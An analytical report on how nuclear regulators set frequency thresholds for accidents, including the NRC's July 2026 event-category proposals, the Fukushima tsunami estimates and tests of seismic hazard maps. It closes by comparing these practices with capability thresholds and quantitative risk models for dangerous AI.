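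An IAEA guide from 2003 reports that some countries design for earthquake shaking with a yearly frequency of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ if they use the mean, or 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ if they use the median. The IAEA is stricter about accidents that would cause a large early release, which it expects designers to "practically eliminate" by making them physically impossible or by showing with high confidence that they are extremely unlikely. Under its guidance, a calculated frequency below some cut-off is not enough by itself.

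Screening events one at a time is safe only if analysts drop few enough of them, because the cut-off doesn't cap their combined frequency. Fifty events, each just under 10⁻⁶ a year and each certain to damage the core, would together contribute almost half the CDF limit of 10⁻⁴. Another of the July 2026 proposals would let owners change a plant without asking the NRC if the change adds less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the CDF, but it limits accumulation by requiring the plant's total CDF to stay below 10⁻⁴.

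The list of events also has to be complete before anyone rules any of them out. For new reactor designs, NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) therefore recommends "starting with a blank sheet of paper" instead of a predefined list. Designers are then more likely to find hazards specific to their reactor, though they cannot prove that they have found every hazard.

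### Several independent barriers

Defence in depth also makes a disputed frequency matter less, because a release requires several other failures too. The frequency itself remains as uncertain as before.

Suppose three barriers stand between a fault and a release, and each fails one time in a hundred. If they fail independently, the fault causes a release one time in a million. Two experts who put the fault's frequency at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² a year would then put the frequency of a release at 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸, and could agree that both are negligible. But if the fault has a one-in-a-hundred chance of disabling all three barriers at once, releases happen about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁴ times a year, depending on which expert is right, and the dispute matters again. The tsunami at Fukushima in 2011 disabled several layers of protection at once.

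So the barriers must be independent, and experts can dispute their independence as fiercely as they dispute a frequency. Engineers cannot make earthquakes rarer, but they can make the barriers more independent by putting generators in separate buildings, keeping some on high ground, or buying them from different makers.

The dispute over the Jocassee dam shows how an extra barrier can make a disagreement about frequency matter less. With Duke's failure rate for the dam, floods added 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ a year to Oconee's core damage frequency, and with the NRC's rate they added 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. If new protection stopped nine out of ten of these accidents, the figures would be 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The two estimates would still differ by a factor of about 21, but even with the NRC's rate, the floods alone would no longer put the plant over the limit of 10⁻⁴ a year.

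Some protection doesn't depend much on what caused the accident. After Fukushima, American plants bought portable pumps and generators under a programme called FLEX. Owners could buy the equipment without first settling which hazard was most likely. In a July 2026 letter to the NRC, the Nuclear Energy Institute wrote that FLEX had cut core damage frequency by about a factor of two. The institute represents the industry and so is an interested party, and a twofold reduction is small compared with a hundredfold disagreement about the frequency.

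### The event categories proposed in July 2026

The July 2026 proposals would combine several of these practices into one scheme. Executive Order 14300 had directed the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments focus on credible, realistic risks. The NRC says its main licensing rules use the term "design basis event" without defining it generally or giving criteria for choosing such events. Staff have traditionally worked from a list of events drawn up for large water-cooled reactors, which fits other designs poorly.

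The proposed rule defines two categories of event, and a draft guide, DG-1454, supplies the numbers. ACRS summarises them:

| Category | Frequency of the initiating event (per reactor-year) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Design-basis event | 10⁻⁴ or more | Conservative analysis by traditional methods |
| Beyond-design-basis event | From 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁴ | Realistic analysis, with an evaluation of the main uncertainties |
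| Not credible | Below 10⁻⁶ | None, unless another regulation requires it |

Analysts use the upper 95 percent confidence bound on an event's frequency, not the mean, to place it in one of the first two categories. For the lowest category, ACRS says only that analysts must consider uncertainties. For a beyond-design-basis event, analysts may count on ordinary equipment that the event hasn't disabled. The applicant must also show that defence in depth is adequate and address "cliff-edge effects", where a slightly worse event would have far worse results.

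The scheme uses the frequency of initiating events because calculating the frequency of a whole accident sequence usually takes a full PRA, and the older licensing rules don't require all of that analysis. This makes the scheme less work to use, but it doesn't account for how bad the event would be. A fairly harmless fault at 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year gets a conservative analysis, while a catastrophic one at 5 × 10⁻⁷ may get none. ACRS considered the approach viable but suggested adding limits on consequences within each category, as an industry method for advanced reactors already does. That method sorts whole accident sequences and uses different cut-offs, and the committee expected the two systems to cause confusion.

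Some requirements would apply whatever the frequency. Applicants would still have to deal with a loss of all AC power and a failure of the control rods to shut the reactor down. They would also have to assume a substantial release of radioactive material from the fuel when they test the containment. Large pipe breaks would stay under their own rules, including the proposed section 50.46a.

NRC staff discussed the likely effects with the committee on July 8, according to NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026). Kevin Coyne of the NRC said most traditional events would stay in their current categories at existing plants. Accidents in which a control rod shoots out of the core would probably move to a lower category. But the loss of an important electrical bus, which happens about once in a thousand reactor-years, would become a design-basis event, and it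 might be hard to deal with at existing plants. Staff therefore intend that owners who adopt the scheme adopt all of it, because otherwise they could accept the relaxations and ignore the new requirements.

Committee member Robert Martin worried that a low number from a PRA could become a "checkbox" for avoiding analyses that regulators had required because the uncertainties were high. Jacqueline Tulip of the NRC replied that the proposal removes none of those requirements, though an applicant might use a low frequency to argue for an exemption. Coyne added that applicants could also propose their own definitions and thresholds for staff to review. That flexibility makes the thresholds less "determinate" than the executive order's wording suggests.

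ACRS also objected to a statement in DG-1454 that compliance with the older licensing rules automatically provides adequate defence in depth. The committee accepted this for large water-cooled reactors, because regulators wrote the rules from experience with them. But a reactor with a different coolant could have weaknesses that regulators did not anticipate, so the committee thought many applicants with such designs would need a separate assessment.

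The scheme would be mandatory for applications that the NRC receives under the older licensing rules at least 180 days after the final rule takes effect, and voluntary for existing plants. The NRC published the proposal on July 16 and took written comments until August 31. It asked the public specific questions about many parts of the package, but none about these categories. As of August, it expected to publish the final rule in December 2026.

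### What a disputed frequency does to the categories

The 95 percent bound gives some protection against ignorance, because a poorly known event has a high upper bound and so gets a stricter analysis. But if an event has never happened, it would take about 19,200 reactor-years of data to lower the bound to 10⁻⁴ using a Jeffreys prior, and about 1.9 million to lower it to 10⁻⁶, while American reactors have run for only about 4,000. The thresholds can therefore be "data-backed" for the loss of an electrical bus, but an applicant who wants to call an unprecedented event "not credible" needs models or expert judgement.

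The category then depends on disputed models and expert estimates. For breaks wider than 14 inches in pressurized-water reactors, the pipe-break panel's pooled 95th percentile is 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which would count as not credible. The study's upper bound on the mean, which allows for disagreement among the panellists, is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ a year, so the breaks would need a realistic analysis. The scheme doesn't apply to these breaks, but applicants would have to choose between such figures for any event whose frequency comes from a panel.

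The middle category spans only a factor of 100, so two estimates that differ by that much cannot both fall inside it. Smaller differences can also put estimates in different categories, as with the Jocassee dam. On the NRC's figures, a failure of the dam would be a design-basis event, while Duke's median of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ would put it in the middle category unless the error factor was above about 8.

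As with a rule based on the mean, applicants face less demanding requirements if they claim less uncertainty. If an event's median frequency is 3 × 10⁻⁵, an error factor of 4 gives an upper bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which requires a conservative analysis, while an error factor of 3 gives 9 × 10⁻⁵, which allows a realistic one. An applicant could also split one event into several rarer ones until each falls below a cut-off. The guide is supposed to describe acceptable ways of grouping events, and reviewers will need to enforce them.

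Even the choice of measure can change a site's hazard class. NRC staff tested an industry proposal to match earthquake investigations to a site's hazard level. Two measures from building codes put their example site in the low class, while the shaking used for the more demanding design categories put it in the medium or high class.

An error at the lower boundary is more dangerous, because an event wrongly placed below 10⁻⁶ may get no attention. If an event is wrongly moved from conservative to realistic analysis, it still gets attention, and the analyst must still look for cliff edges. When credible estimates fall on both sides of 10⁻⁶, it is sensible to do the realistic analysis anyway, which will often take less work than settling the dispute.

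### What bounding costs

Pessimistic assumptions compound when a calculation multiplies them. Suppose a calculation multiplies five uncertain inputs, each with an error factor of 3, and a cautious analyst sets every one at its 95th percentile. The result is 3⁵, or 243, times the median. If the uncertainties are independent, the true 95th percentile is only about 12 times the median, and the chance that the real value exceeds the analyst's figure is about one in 8,500. If all five inputs depend on the same doubtful theory, that chance is one in twenty. Someone who sees only the final number can't tell which of these two bounds it is.

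Uneven pessimism also hides which risks matter most. Suppose fires really contribute 10⁻⁵ a year to a plant's CDF and floods 2 × 10⁻⁶, but analysts multiply the flood figure by 20 to be safe. Floods then appear four times as important as fires. If the owner spends the budget on halving the flood risk, the CDF falls by 10⁻⁶ a year, whereas halving the fire risk would have lowered it by 5 × 10⁻⁶.

The design rules have this unevenness built in. New American plants must withstand a tornado with an expected frequency at the site of 10⁻⁷ a year, while the earthquake rules start from shaking with an expected frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year. Safety margins in earthquake design narrow the gap but don't close it.

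Preparing for a rare event can make a plant worse at handling a common one. The largest pipe break would empty the reactor within seconds, and the rules assume that outside power fails at the same moment, so diesel generators had to start and take up load in about ten seconds. Owners repeatedly tested these fast starts from cold, which wore out the engines. A loss of outside power without a pipe break is far more frequent, and although it leaves more time to start the generators, they still have to work. In 1984 the NRC urged owners to do fewer fast cold starts. Owners had also installed heavy steel restraints to stop broken pipes from whipping about, but these made the welds harder to inspect. In 1987 the NRC let owners remove the restraints from pipes that they could show would leak detectably before breaking.

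Defenders of bounding can fairly reply that these are arguments for choosing the bounds better. Emergency cooling designed for the largest break also helps with many accidents that nobody listed, and an applicant can't avoid a deterministic requirement by reporting a smaller error factor. A PRA is better for ranking risks, so it makes sense to use realistic estimates to decide where to spend money. It also makes sense to keep some fixed requirements in case those estimates are wrong. ACRS took a similar position in July 2026, welcoming justified cuts in excessive conservatism but warning that removing detailed requirements could create new weaknesses.

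More seriously, events can exceed the worst case a plant was designed for. Gürpinar, Godoy and Johnson explain in *Considerations for Beyond Design Basis External Hazards in NPP Safety Analysis* that operators of existing plants have had to consider hazards beyond the design basis because perceptions of the hazards and methods for assessing them changed, and sometimes because an event exceeded the design basis. Most of the re-evaluations and upgrades since the early 1980s concerned earthquakes, the only hazard for which an accepted international practice developed.

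Duke had built Oconee's five-foot flood walls for a flood just under that height, but in 1992 another Duke study estimated the flood at 12.5 to 16.8 feet. Such a wall works until the water reaches the top, then provides almost no protection. Under the British principles and DG-1454, analysts should look for this kind of cliff edge. Adding one foot to the assumed flood would have exposed the weakness without requiring agreement on how often the dam fails.

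## How the estimates have fared against experience

By the end of 2012, the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. In that time, some of the fuel had melted in several reactors, earthquakes had shaken others harder than their designers assumed, and a tsunami had flooded one plant. These events are a rough check on the frequency estimates.

### Calculated and observed core damage

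In the period the NRC counts, American power reactors have had one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island. Apostolakis (2014), in *Beware of the Assumptions*, divides this event by 3,839 reactor-years and gets 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ a year, with a 90 percent range from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁴. The core damage frequencies (CDFs) that analysts had calculated for 61 American reactors have a lower average, 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

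The observed rate, one accident in 3,839 reactor-years, is more than five times the calculated rate of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. But a single accident is weak evidence that the calculated rate is too low, because even at that rate the chance of at least one accident in 3,839 reactor-years is about one in six.

A fairer test uses a forecast that analysts made before the accident. Siu and colleagues note that the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 implied about 5 × 10⁻³ accidents a year in a fleet of a hundred reactors, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance is again about one in six. So the American record doesn't refute even the study that the Lewis review criticised. But it doesn't support the study much either, because the chance of no more than one accident would still have been 43 percent if the true frequency had been ten times higher.

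The worldwide record contains more accidents, but analysts disagree about which ones to count. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counts eight reactors in 15,247 reactor-years. Besides Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima, his list includes two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) puts the number at three to five, where a CDF of 10⁻⁴ would lead one to expect about one. With Raju's reactor-years, the possible counts give:

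| Accidents counted | Number | Observed rate (per reactor-year) | Chance of at least this many if the true frequency is 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | 3 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% |
| The same, with Fukushima as three | 5 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2% |
| Raju's list, with Fukushima as one | 6 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5% |
| Raju's list, with Fukushima as three | 8 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.02% |

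Raju argues that Fukushima should count as three accidents because all three reactors contribute to the reactor-years. That is right for the average rate. But the last column assumes that accidents happen independently, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so for that column the rows that count Fukushima once are the better guide. Those rows are fairly good evidence that the worldwide average has been above 10⁻⁴, especially if the French and German accidents belong on the list.

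Raju draws a much stronger conclusion. Reactor makers had calculated CDFs of 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ for the EPR, a French design, and 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ for the American AP1000. Starting from a flat prior, he finds a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true frequency is as low as the EPR figure. If he assumes that safety improves steadily over time, the probability rises only to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

He compares calculations for new designs with accidents at old reactors, and his allowance for improvement is too small to account for the difference. He assumes that reactors have become at most 50 times safer since the industry began. If today's frequency were 7 × 10⁻⁷, the earliest reactors would have had a frequency of at most 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the whole record should contain about 0.13 accidents instead of eight. The assumption therefore rules out the makers' claim almost by itself. The claim can be true only if the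 new designs are several hundred times safer than the average reactor so far. The record can't disprove this, but it is a good reason to ask for strong evidence.

### Whether old accidents count against today's plants

Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, objects to pooling the record at all because pooling assumes that Three Mile Island and today's plants are exchangeable. After that accident, the NRC changed its rules on equipment, operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own institute to oversee operators. He compares the problem to an astronaut's before a sixth space mission, when one of the first five has failed. The failure rate is one in five whichever mission failed, but the astronaut should be much more worried if it was the fifth than if it was the first.

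Siu and colleagues, who also reject pooling, list published estimates based on accident counts. These estimates range from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³, partly because analysts choose different groups of reactors. The highest comes from counting only boiling-water reactors with Fukushima's type of containment or a closely related one.

Some evidence suggests that the industry has learned. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compiles 174 accidents at nuclear energy facilities, including mines and fuel factories. The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell from the 1970s and dropped sharply after Chernobyl in 1986, to between 0.002 and 0.003 per reactor per year. The decline since then is not statistically significant. The typical accident also became less expensive after Three Mile Island, but the most expensive accidents came to account for most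 of the total cost. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 percent of the damage from all 174 accidents.

Wheatley and colleagues answer the exchangeability objection by noting that insurers price risks from past losses even though their customers learn from accidents. This is a reasonable defence of using the record, but insurers have data on far more losses. The record also can't show how much safer the repairs after each accident made the plants. Fixing the fault that caused the last accident does little about undiscovered faults. Engineers could also have said after Chernobyl that the past no longer applied.

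For the American fleet, the gap between the estimates and experience is only fivefold, which either learning or chance could explain. Replacing a plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) result with the worldwide average would be a mistake, because it would hide which plants need work. But if an owner calculates a core damage frequency (CDF) a hundred times below that average, the regulator should ask which changes to the plant account for the difference.

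PRA estimates have been more accurate where there is plenty of data. Siu and colleagues report that estimated component failure rates generally agree with later operating experience, as do the results for four of the five types of safety system that NRC studies compared. In early PRAs, some initiating-event frequencies based on expert judgement turned out to be too high. These checks cover fairly common failures, so they don't test whether analysts have missed a rare event that disables many components together.

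Some PRA specialists blame the gap between calculated and observed accident rates on the limited scope of many PRAs, which leave out earthquakes, floods or accidents during shutdown. This is a defense of the method, but it doesn't justify treating an incomplete result as the plant's total risk.

Analysts' choices can greatly affect calculated accident frequencies. Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, found that calculated CDFs for 11 Japanese pressurized-water reactors average 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, about a tenth of the average for American plants of the same generation. Both averages exclude earthquakes and floods. The Japanese owners added safety equipment after Fukushima, but an earlier assessment found that one major addition, a separate emergency facility, only halved the CDF. Japanese analysts also use lower failure rates for several important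 components, some by about a factor of ten. Narukawa and colleagues could not determine how much each difference contributed without recalculating the PRAs.

Many of the current Japanese figures are higher than those from 2004, even though the plants have more equipment now. The simplest explanation is that the 2004 figures were too low.

### The tsunami estimates for Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent waves about 13 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where the ground around four of the six reactors was 10 metres above the reference sea level. The flood disabled 12 of the 13 diesel generators, and the cores of the three reactors that had been running melted. Raju calculates that if the generators failed independently, each with a one-in-ten chance, the chance of losing 12 would be about 10⁻¹¹.

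The Fukushima Daiichi site was originally a bluff 30 to 35 metres high. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), cut it down in the 1960s. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, TEPCO probably did this mainly to reduce the cost of pumping cooling water uphill, and it assumed from recent historical records that flooding was not a risk at the lower level.

TEPCO estimated the height of the largest tsunami several times. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, give most of the figures:

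| When | Basis of TEPCO's estimate | Height (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Measurement of a 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 |
| After 2002 | Standard Japanese method, with earthquakes of about magnitude 7.5 | 5.7 |
| 2008 | Larger earthquake off Fukushima, using a government research body's fault models | 8.4–10.2 |
| 2008 | Researchers' model of a tsunami in the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 |
| 2009 | Updated seabed and tide data | 6.1 |

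For the larger earthquake, Japan Press Weekly gives a range of 8.4 to 15.7 metres. The upper figure is the highest point the water would reach on the site.

TEPCO's engineers had presented a method for calculating tsunami probabilities at a 2006 conference, according to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International. Reuters reported after the accident that their paper, on its most cautious assumptions, gave a roughly 10 percent chance that a tsunami would test or overrun the plant's defences within fifty years. That is about 2 × 10⁻³ a year, which is very high for an event that could disable a whole plant.

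The official figure of 5.7 metres was too low because it was based on the assumption that the waters off Fukushima would never produce a much larger earthquake than those on record. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) had divided the sea off eastern Japan into eight segments and assigned each a maximum earthquake based on a past one. TEPCO varied details such as the angle of the fault, but not this assumption. Earlier assessments had assumed an earthquake of about magnitude 8 for the deep trench farther offshore. The earthquake data used to check the site covered only about 400 years.

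The same method gave 13.6 metres at the Onagawa plant, farther north, because larger earthquakes had struck nearby. The seismologist Masataka Ando had already argued in 1975 that the last large earthquake on such a fault may not be the largest possible. JSCE later explained that its system had used the largest recorded tsunami as a benchmark and relied on engineers to incorporate new knowledge.

By 2008, TEPCO had the new knowledge, but it asked JSCE to review the question rather than changing the plant. It gave the regulator the results only on March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a spokesman said the company had assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". No one had recorded a large tsunami from that stretch of the trench, so the company had to base its model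 on an 1896 earthquake farther north.

TEPCO could have allowed for reasonable doubt about the 2008 calculation without dismissing the result. The tsunami of 869 was one event in about 1,140 years, which suggests a frequency of roughly 9 × 10⁻⁴ a year. If an analyst had given only a one-in-five chance that such a tsunami would flood the plant and damage a core, the mean contribution to core damage frequency would have been 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year. That alone exceeds the usual limit of 10⁻⁴ for accidents of every kind.

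TEPCO also looked for sand left by older tsunamis. Synolakis and Kânoğlu found conflicting accounts of the results. In one, the company found no deposits. In another, it found some north of the plant, up to 4 metres above sea level, and dismissed them. A seismologist on the official investigation pointed out that nobody should expect a record of great damage where there used to be a high cliff.

The regulator did little to make TEPCO act. The IAEA found that no Japanese rule required owners to reassess tsunami hazards when new evidence appeared, and that nobody took interim measures while the trial calculations were being checked. Better flood protection for the generators would have been a useful interim measure. The only generator that survived stood on ground 3 metres higher than the first four reactors, and workers used it to save reactors 5 and 6.

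Onagawa's owner dealt with similar ignorance much better. In 1968, a company committee concluded from interviews with local people that the largest tsunami would probably be about 3 metres high. But the company knew of great tsunamis in 869 and 1611, and although it didn't know how high they had been at the site, it built the plant at 14.8 metres. In 2011 the ground sank by a metre and the sea rose to about 13 metres, so the main wave stopped less than a metre below the plant. Some water still got into a basement through a pump conduit, but enough generators survived to cool the reactors.

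The official tsunami estimate was badly wrong, but after 2008 TEPCO's failure to act on its own later estimates was probably the more important error. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) goes further, arguing that TEPCO and the regulator could conceivably have predicted a massive tsunami if they had followed international practice. The International House of Japan (2026) cites American reviews that blamed a weak safety culture, including a reluctance to challenge assumptions. Investigators had the advantage of hindsight, however, because they looked for the warnings that came true without also looking for other alarming calculations that came to nothing.

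### Reactors shaken beyond their design values

In July 2007, an earthquake shook parts of the seven-reactor Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Japan with more than twice the acceleration they were designed for. A transformer caught fire and a little radioactive water escaped, but the reactors shut down and stayed cool. In August 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna plant more strongly than it was designed for. The plant lost outside power and one of its four diesel generators failed, but inspectors found no significant damage to safety equipment, and the NRC allowed the reactors to restart that November.

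The American Nuclear Society reports that the shaking at Fukushima also exceeded design values, by up to 25 percent in a few places, yet the safety systems worked until the tsunami arrived. Engineers build large margins into earthquake designs, so the reactors could tolerate an error in the estimated shaking, but the tsunami defences had no comparable margin.

Three such earthquakes occurred within five years, but three is about the number to expect in half a century if hazard estimates from the 1990s are right. The IAEA cites studies from that decade that found average intervals of 1,000 to 100,000 years between earthquakes as strong as the ones plants were designed for, with a median of 10,000 years. If that range covers 90 percent of a lognormal distribution, the mean frequency is 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ a year. With about 200 plant sites around the world, shaking would exceed the design values somewhere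 about once in 19 years, or between two and three times in half a century. The total is therefore weak evidence that designers systematically underestimate the hazard, though the concentration of cases in Japan suggests that the design values there were too low.

### Testing earthquake hazard maps

A better test compares forecasts with shaking at many places, including those where nothing happened. Mak and Schorlemmer (2016), in *A Comparison between the Forecast by the United States National Seismic Hazard Maps*, did this for four versions of the US Geological Survey's maps, published between 1996 and 2014. For California they used instruments at 690 stations. The central and eastern states had too few instruments, so they used the public's responses to an online questionnaire about what they felt.

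The method is to count the sites where shaking exceeded the level that the map predicts for a given interval. Suppose 150 stations each operate for ten years. Shaking that should occur once in 100 years at each station should affect about 14 of them at least once. If the true frequency is twice as high, it should affect about 27, a clear difference. Neighbouring stations record the same earthquakes, so Mak and Schorlemmer repeatedly drew random sets of stations at least 25 kilometres apart, or 50 kilometres in the east.

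The maps did fairly well. Observed peak accelerations generally agreed with the forecasts in both regions. For the slower shaking that matters more to tall buildings, the California forecasts were too high at intervals of up to 200 years. Some of the records were older than the 2008 and 2014 maps, so only the earlier versions were truly tested as forecasts.

Mak and Schorlemmer also calculated how large an error their test could detect. For 100-year shaking in California, the test would very probably have detected a true frequency more than twice the forecast. For 400-year shaking, the true frequency would have to be about three times the forecast, and another 15 years of data would lower that threshold only to about 2.2 times.

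Reactor designers need estimates for much rarer shaking. In the example with 150 stations, 10,000-year shaking should strike an average of 0.15 stations in ten years. Even if it were ten times as frequent, there would be a 22 percent chance that no station would record any in that time.

Scientists have therefore argued about whether probabilistic earthquake hazard analysis is testable at all. The statisticians Philip Stark and David Freedman wrote in 2003 that without tests against relevant data, "there is little reason to believe the probability estimates". Mak and Schorlemmer call this view extreme. They argue that scientists can also test a model's parts separately, for instance by comparing its predicted earthquake rates with later earthquakes, and that sound parts should produce a sound result.

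That conclusion holds only if the parts still work for earthquakes larger than any in the data, and the Fukushima estimates failed for such an earthquake. Mak and Schorlemmer sensibly want users to know how much of their confidence rests on direct evidence and how much on physical theory. There is now some direct evidence for shaking that happens every few hundred years, but most of the confidence about the 10,000-year shaking that matters to reactors has to come from theory.

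Some natural records cover longer periods. If a precariously balanced rock has stood in the same position for 10,000 years, no earthquake in that time has shaken it hard enough to topple it. Ten such rocks, far enough apart to be independent, would provide 100,000 years of evidence about strong shaking. This evidence is uncertain too, because geologists have to estimate how long each rock has been precarious and how much shaking it could survive.

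An analyst can also make a forecast nearly impossible to refute by giving it an uncertainty range so wide that almost any observation falls inside. Regulators discourage this to some extent when they use the mean, because a wider range usually raises the mean.

### Whether repeated elicitations agree

When experts' estimates can't be tested against events, an organiser can at least ask again later and see whether the answer changes. The US Department of Energy did this for the proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain. In 1996, ten experts estimated how often rising magma would cut through the repository. Their combined mean was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, with a 90 percent range of roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁻⁸. By 2008, surveys and drilling had provided new data on buried volcanoes, and a panel of eight estimated about 3 × 10⁻⁸ a year.

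A twofold change is small for such a rare event. It also didn't affect the main regulatory question, because the department could ignore only events rarer than 10⁻⁸ a year, and both means were above that. But most members of the second panel had also served on the first, so they may have anchored on their earlier answers. The agreement shows that the experts' views were stable, but it is weaker evidence for the estimates than agreement between independent panels would be.

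Between 2001 and 2004, the owners of Switzerland's nuclear plants ran a study called PEGASOS at the regulator's request, using the SSHAC process at its highest level. PEGASOS estimated a much higher earthquake hazard than earlier studies had, with wide uncertainty. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at one of the plants, argued in 2005 that the procedure had inflated the uncertainty and that the results conflicted with the historical record. Members of the project and of the original SSHAC defended the procedure.

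The owners then paid for a follow-up, the PEGASOS Refinement Project, which finished in 2013. It used new measurements of the ground at each site and newer models of shaking, and produced lower hazard estimates with narrower ranges. The regulator accepted much of this work but replaced the model of where earthquakes start with one from the Swiss Seismological Service. Although both studies were done at the highest level, the regulator still had to make a further decision to settle the question.

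It is hard to say how much of the reduction came from better data and how much from asking again. The owners had a financial interest in a lower result, but better site measurements were a good scientific reason to repeat the work. To measure how repeatable the process is, an organiser would have to give the same data and question to two panels with no members in common. The Livermore and EPRI studies of the 1980s came closest, and their means differed by a factor of a hundred or more at several sites. But those studies used different methods, so they don't show how far apart two panels following the SSHAC process would be.

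## Which practices carry over to thresholds for AI danger

AI regulation has no equivalent of the nuclear limit on core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year. Developers and legislators have written thresholds for dangerous AI, but these define what a system can do or how much harm would count as a catastrophe, not how often a catastrophe may happen.

### What companies and governments require now

In 2024, 16 AI developers signed commitments at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared what three leading developers had written by July 2026:

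| Developer | Threshold for cyberattacks | Lower threshold for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None since February 2026 | Significant help to people with basic technical training |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm at severe scale |
| OpenAI | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats |

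These are capability thresholds, meaning that the developer tests what a model can do and adds safeguards if it reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a limit on risk, but it gives no figure for severe harm.

The laws don't limit probability either. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but set no maximum probability for one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most capable models to estimate and model their risks, but lets them define their own risk tiers. It also calls for "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are.

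### Fixing the goal in advance

This practice carries over most easily because it requires a value judgement rather than accident records. It works in nuclear regulation because, until recently, plant owners could not propose their own limits, but AI developers write their own and can change them.

Two releases in April 2026 illustrate the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed its model as crossing the cyber threshold and added safeguards. Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from its policy two months earlier, so no threshold in the policy required it to take precautions, though it still could.

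Developers can also revise a threshold once their models reach it. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, read at face value, already applied to Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models. It said this reading did not match the danger it had in mind and that it would probably change the wording. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. The old wording may well have been poor, but the main reason to fix a goal in advance is to prevent this kind of change, so a public body should set the goal.

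That body would also have to decide what the limit applies to. Nuclear limits apply to one reactor for one year. A similar limit for each AI model would let a developer double the permitted risk by releasing two models, so it would make more sense to limit the total risk from all of a developer's systems.

AI harm also has no agreed maximum. The Dutch rule for nuclear accidents, 10⁻³ a year divided by the square of the number of deaths, would allow a disaster that kills eight billion people about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ times a year. No analyst could show that any technology meets this limit. The NRC's objective for early deaths limits an individual's risk to 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. If a disaster kills everyone, each person's risk equals the frequency of the disaster, so this objective would allow it 5 × 10⁻⁷ times a year. The two nuclear rules therefore differ by more than sixteen orders of magnitude. A regulator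 can avoid using either formula by setting a separate frequency limit for each of several sizes of harm, but it still has to choose those limits.

### Splitting a risk into steps

Nuclear analysts know a plant's parts and can test most of them, so they can multiply the frequency of an initiating event by the probabilities that safeguards fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that analysts can't easily break a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates. The model's behaviour can also change whenever its developer trains it further.

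The method works much better for misuse, because the steps belong to the attacker and not to the model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. Suppose that 200 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, that 2 percent succeed, and that each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is

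200 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million per year

If AI raises each of the four numbers by half, the harm rises about fivefold, to $101 million.

The same research group, SaferAI, applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues divided each attack into steps, such as gaining access to a network. As in an event tree, they estimated each step's probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. They estimated that the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios.

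Attackers, unlike earthquakes, respond to circumstances. If a new AI model doubles an attack's chance of success, more people may attempt it, and if twice as many do, the expected number of successful attacks quadruples. Murray and colleagues acknowledge leaving out this link between the number of attackers and their chance of success. Attackers also switch to whichever route is least defended, so a safeguard that blocks 90 percent of attempts today may block a much smaller share next year.

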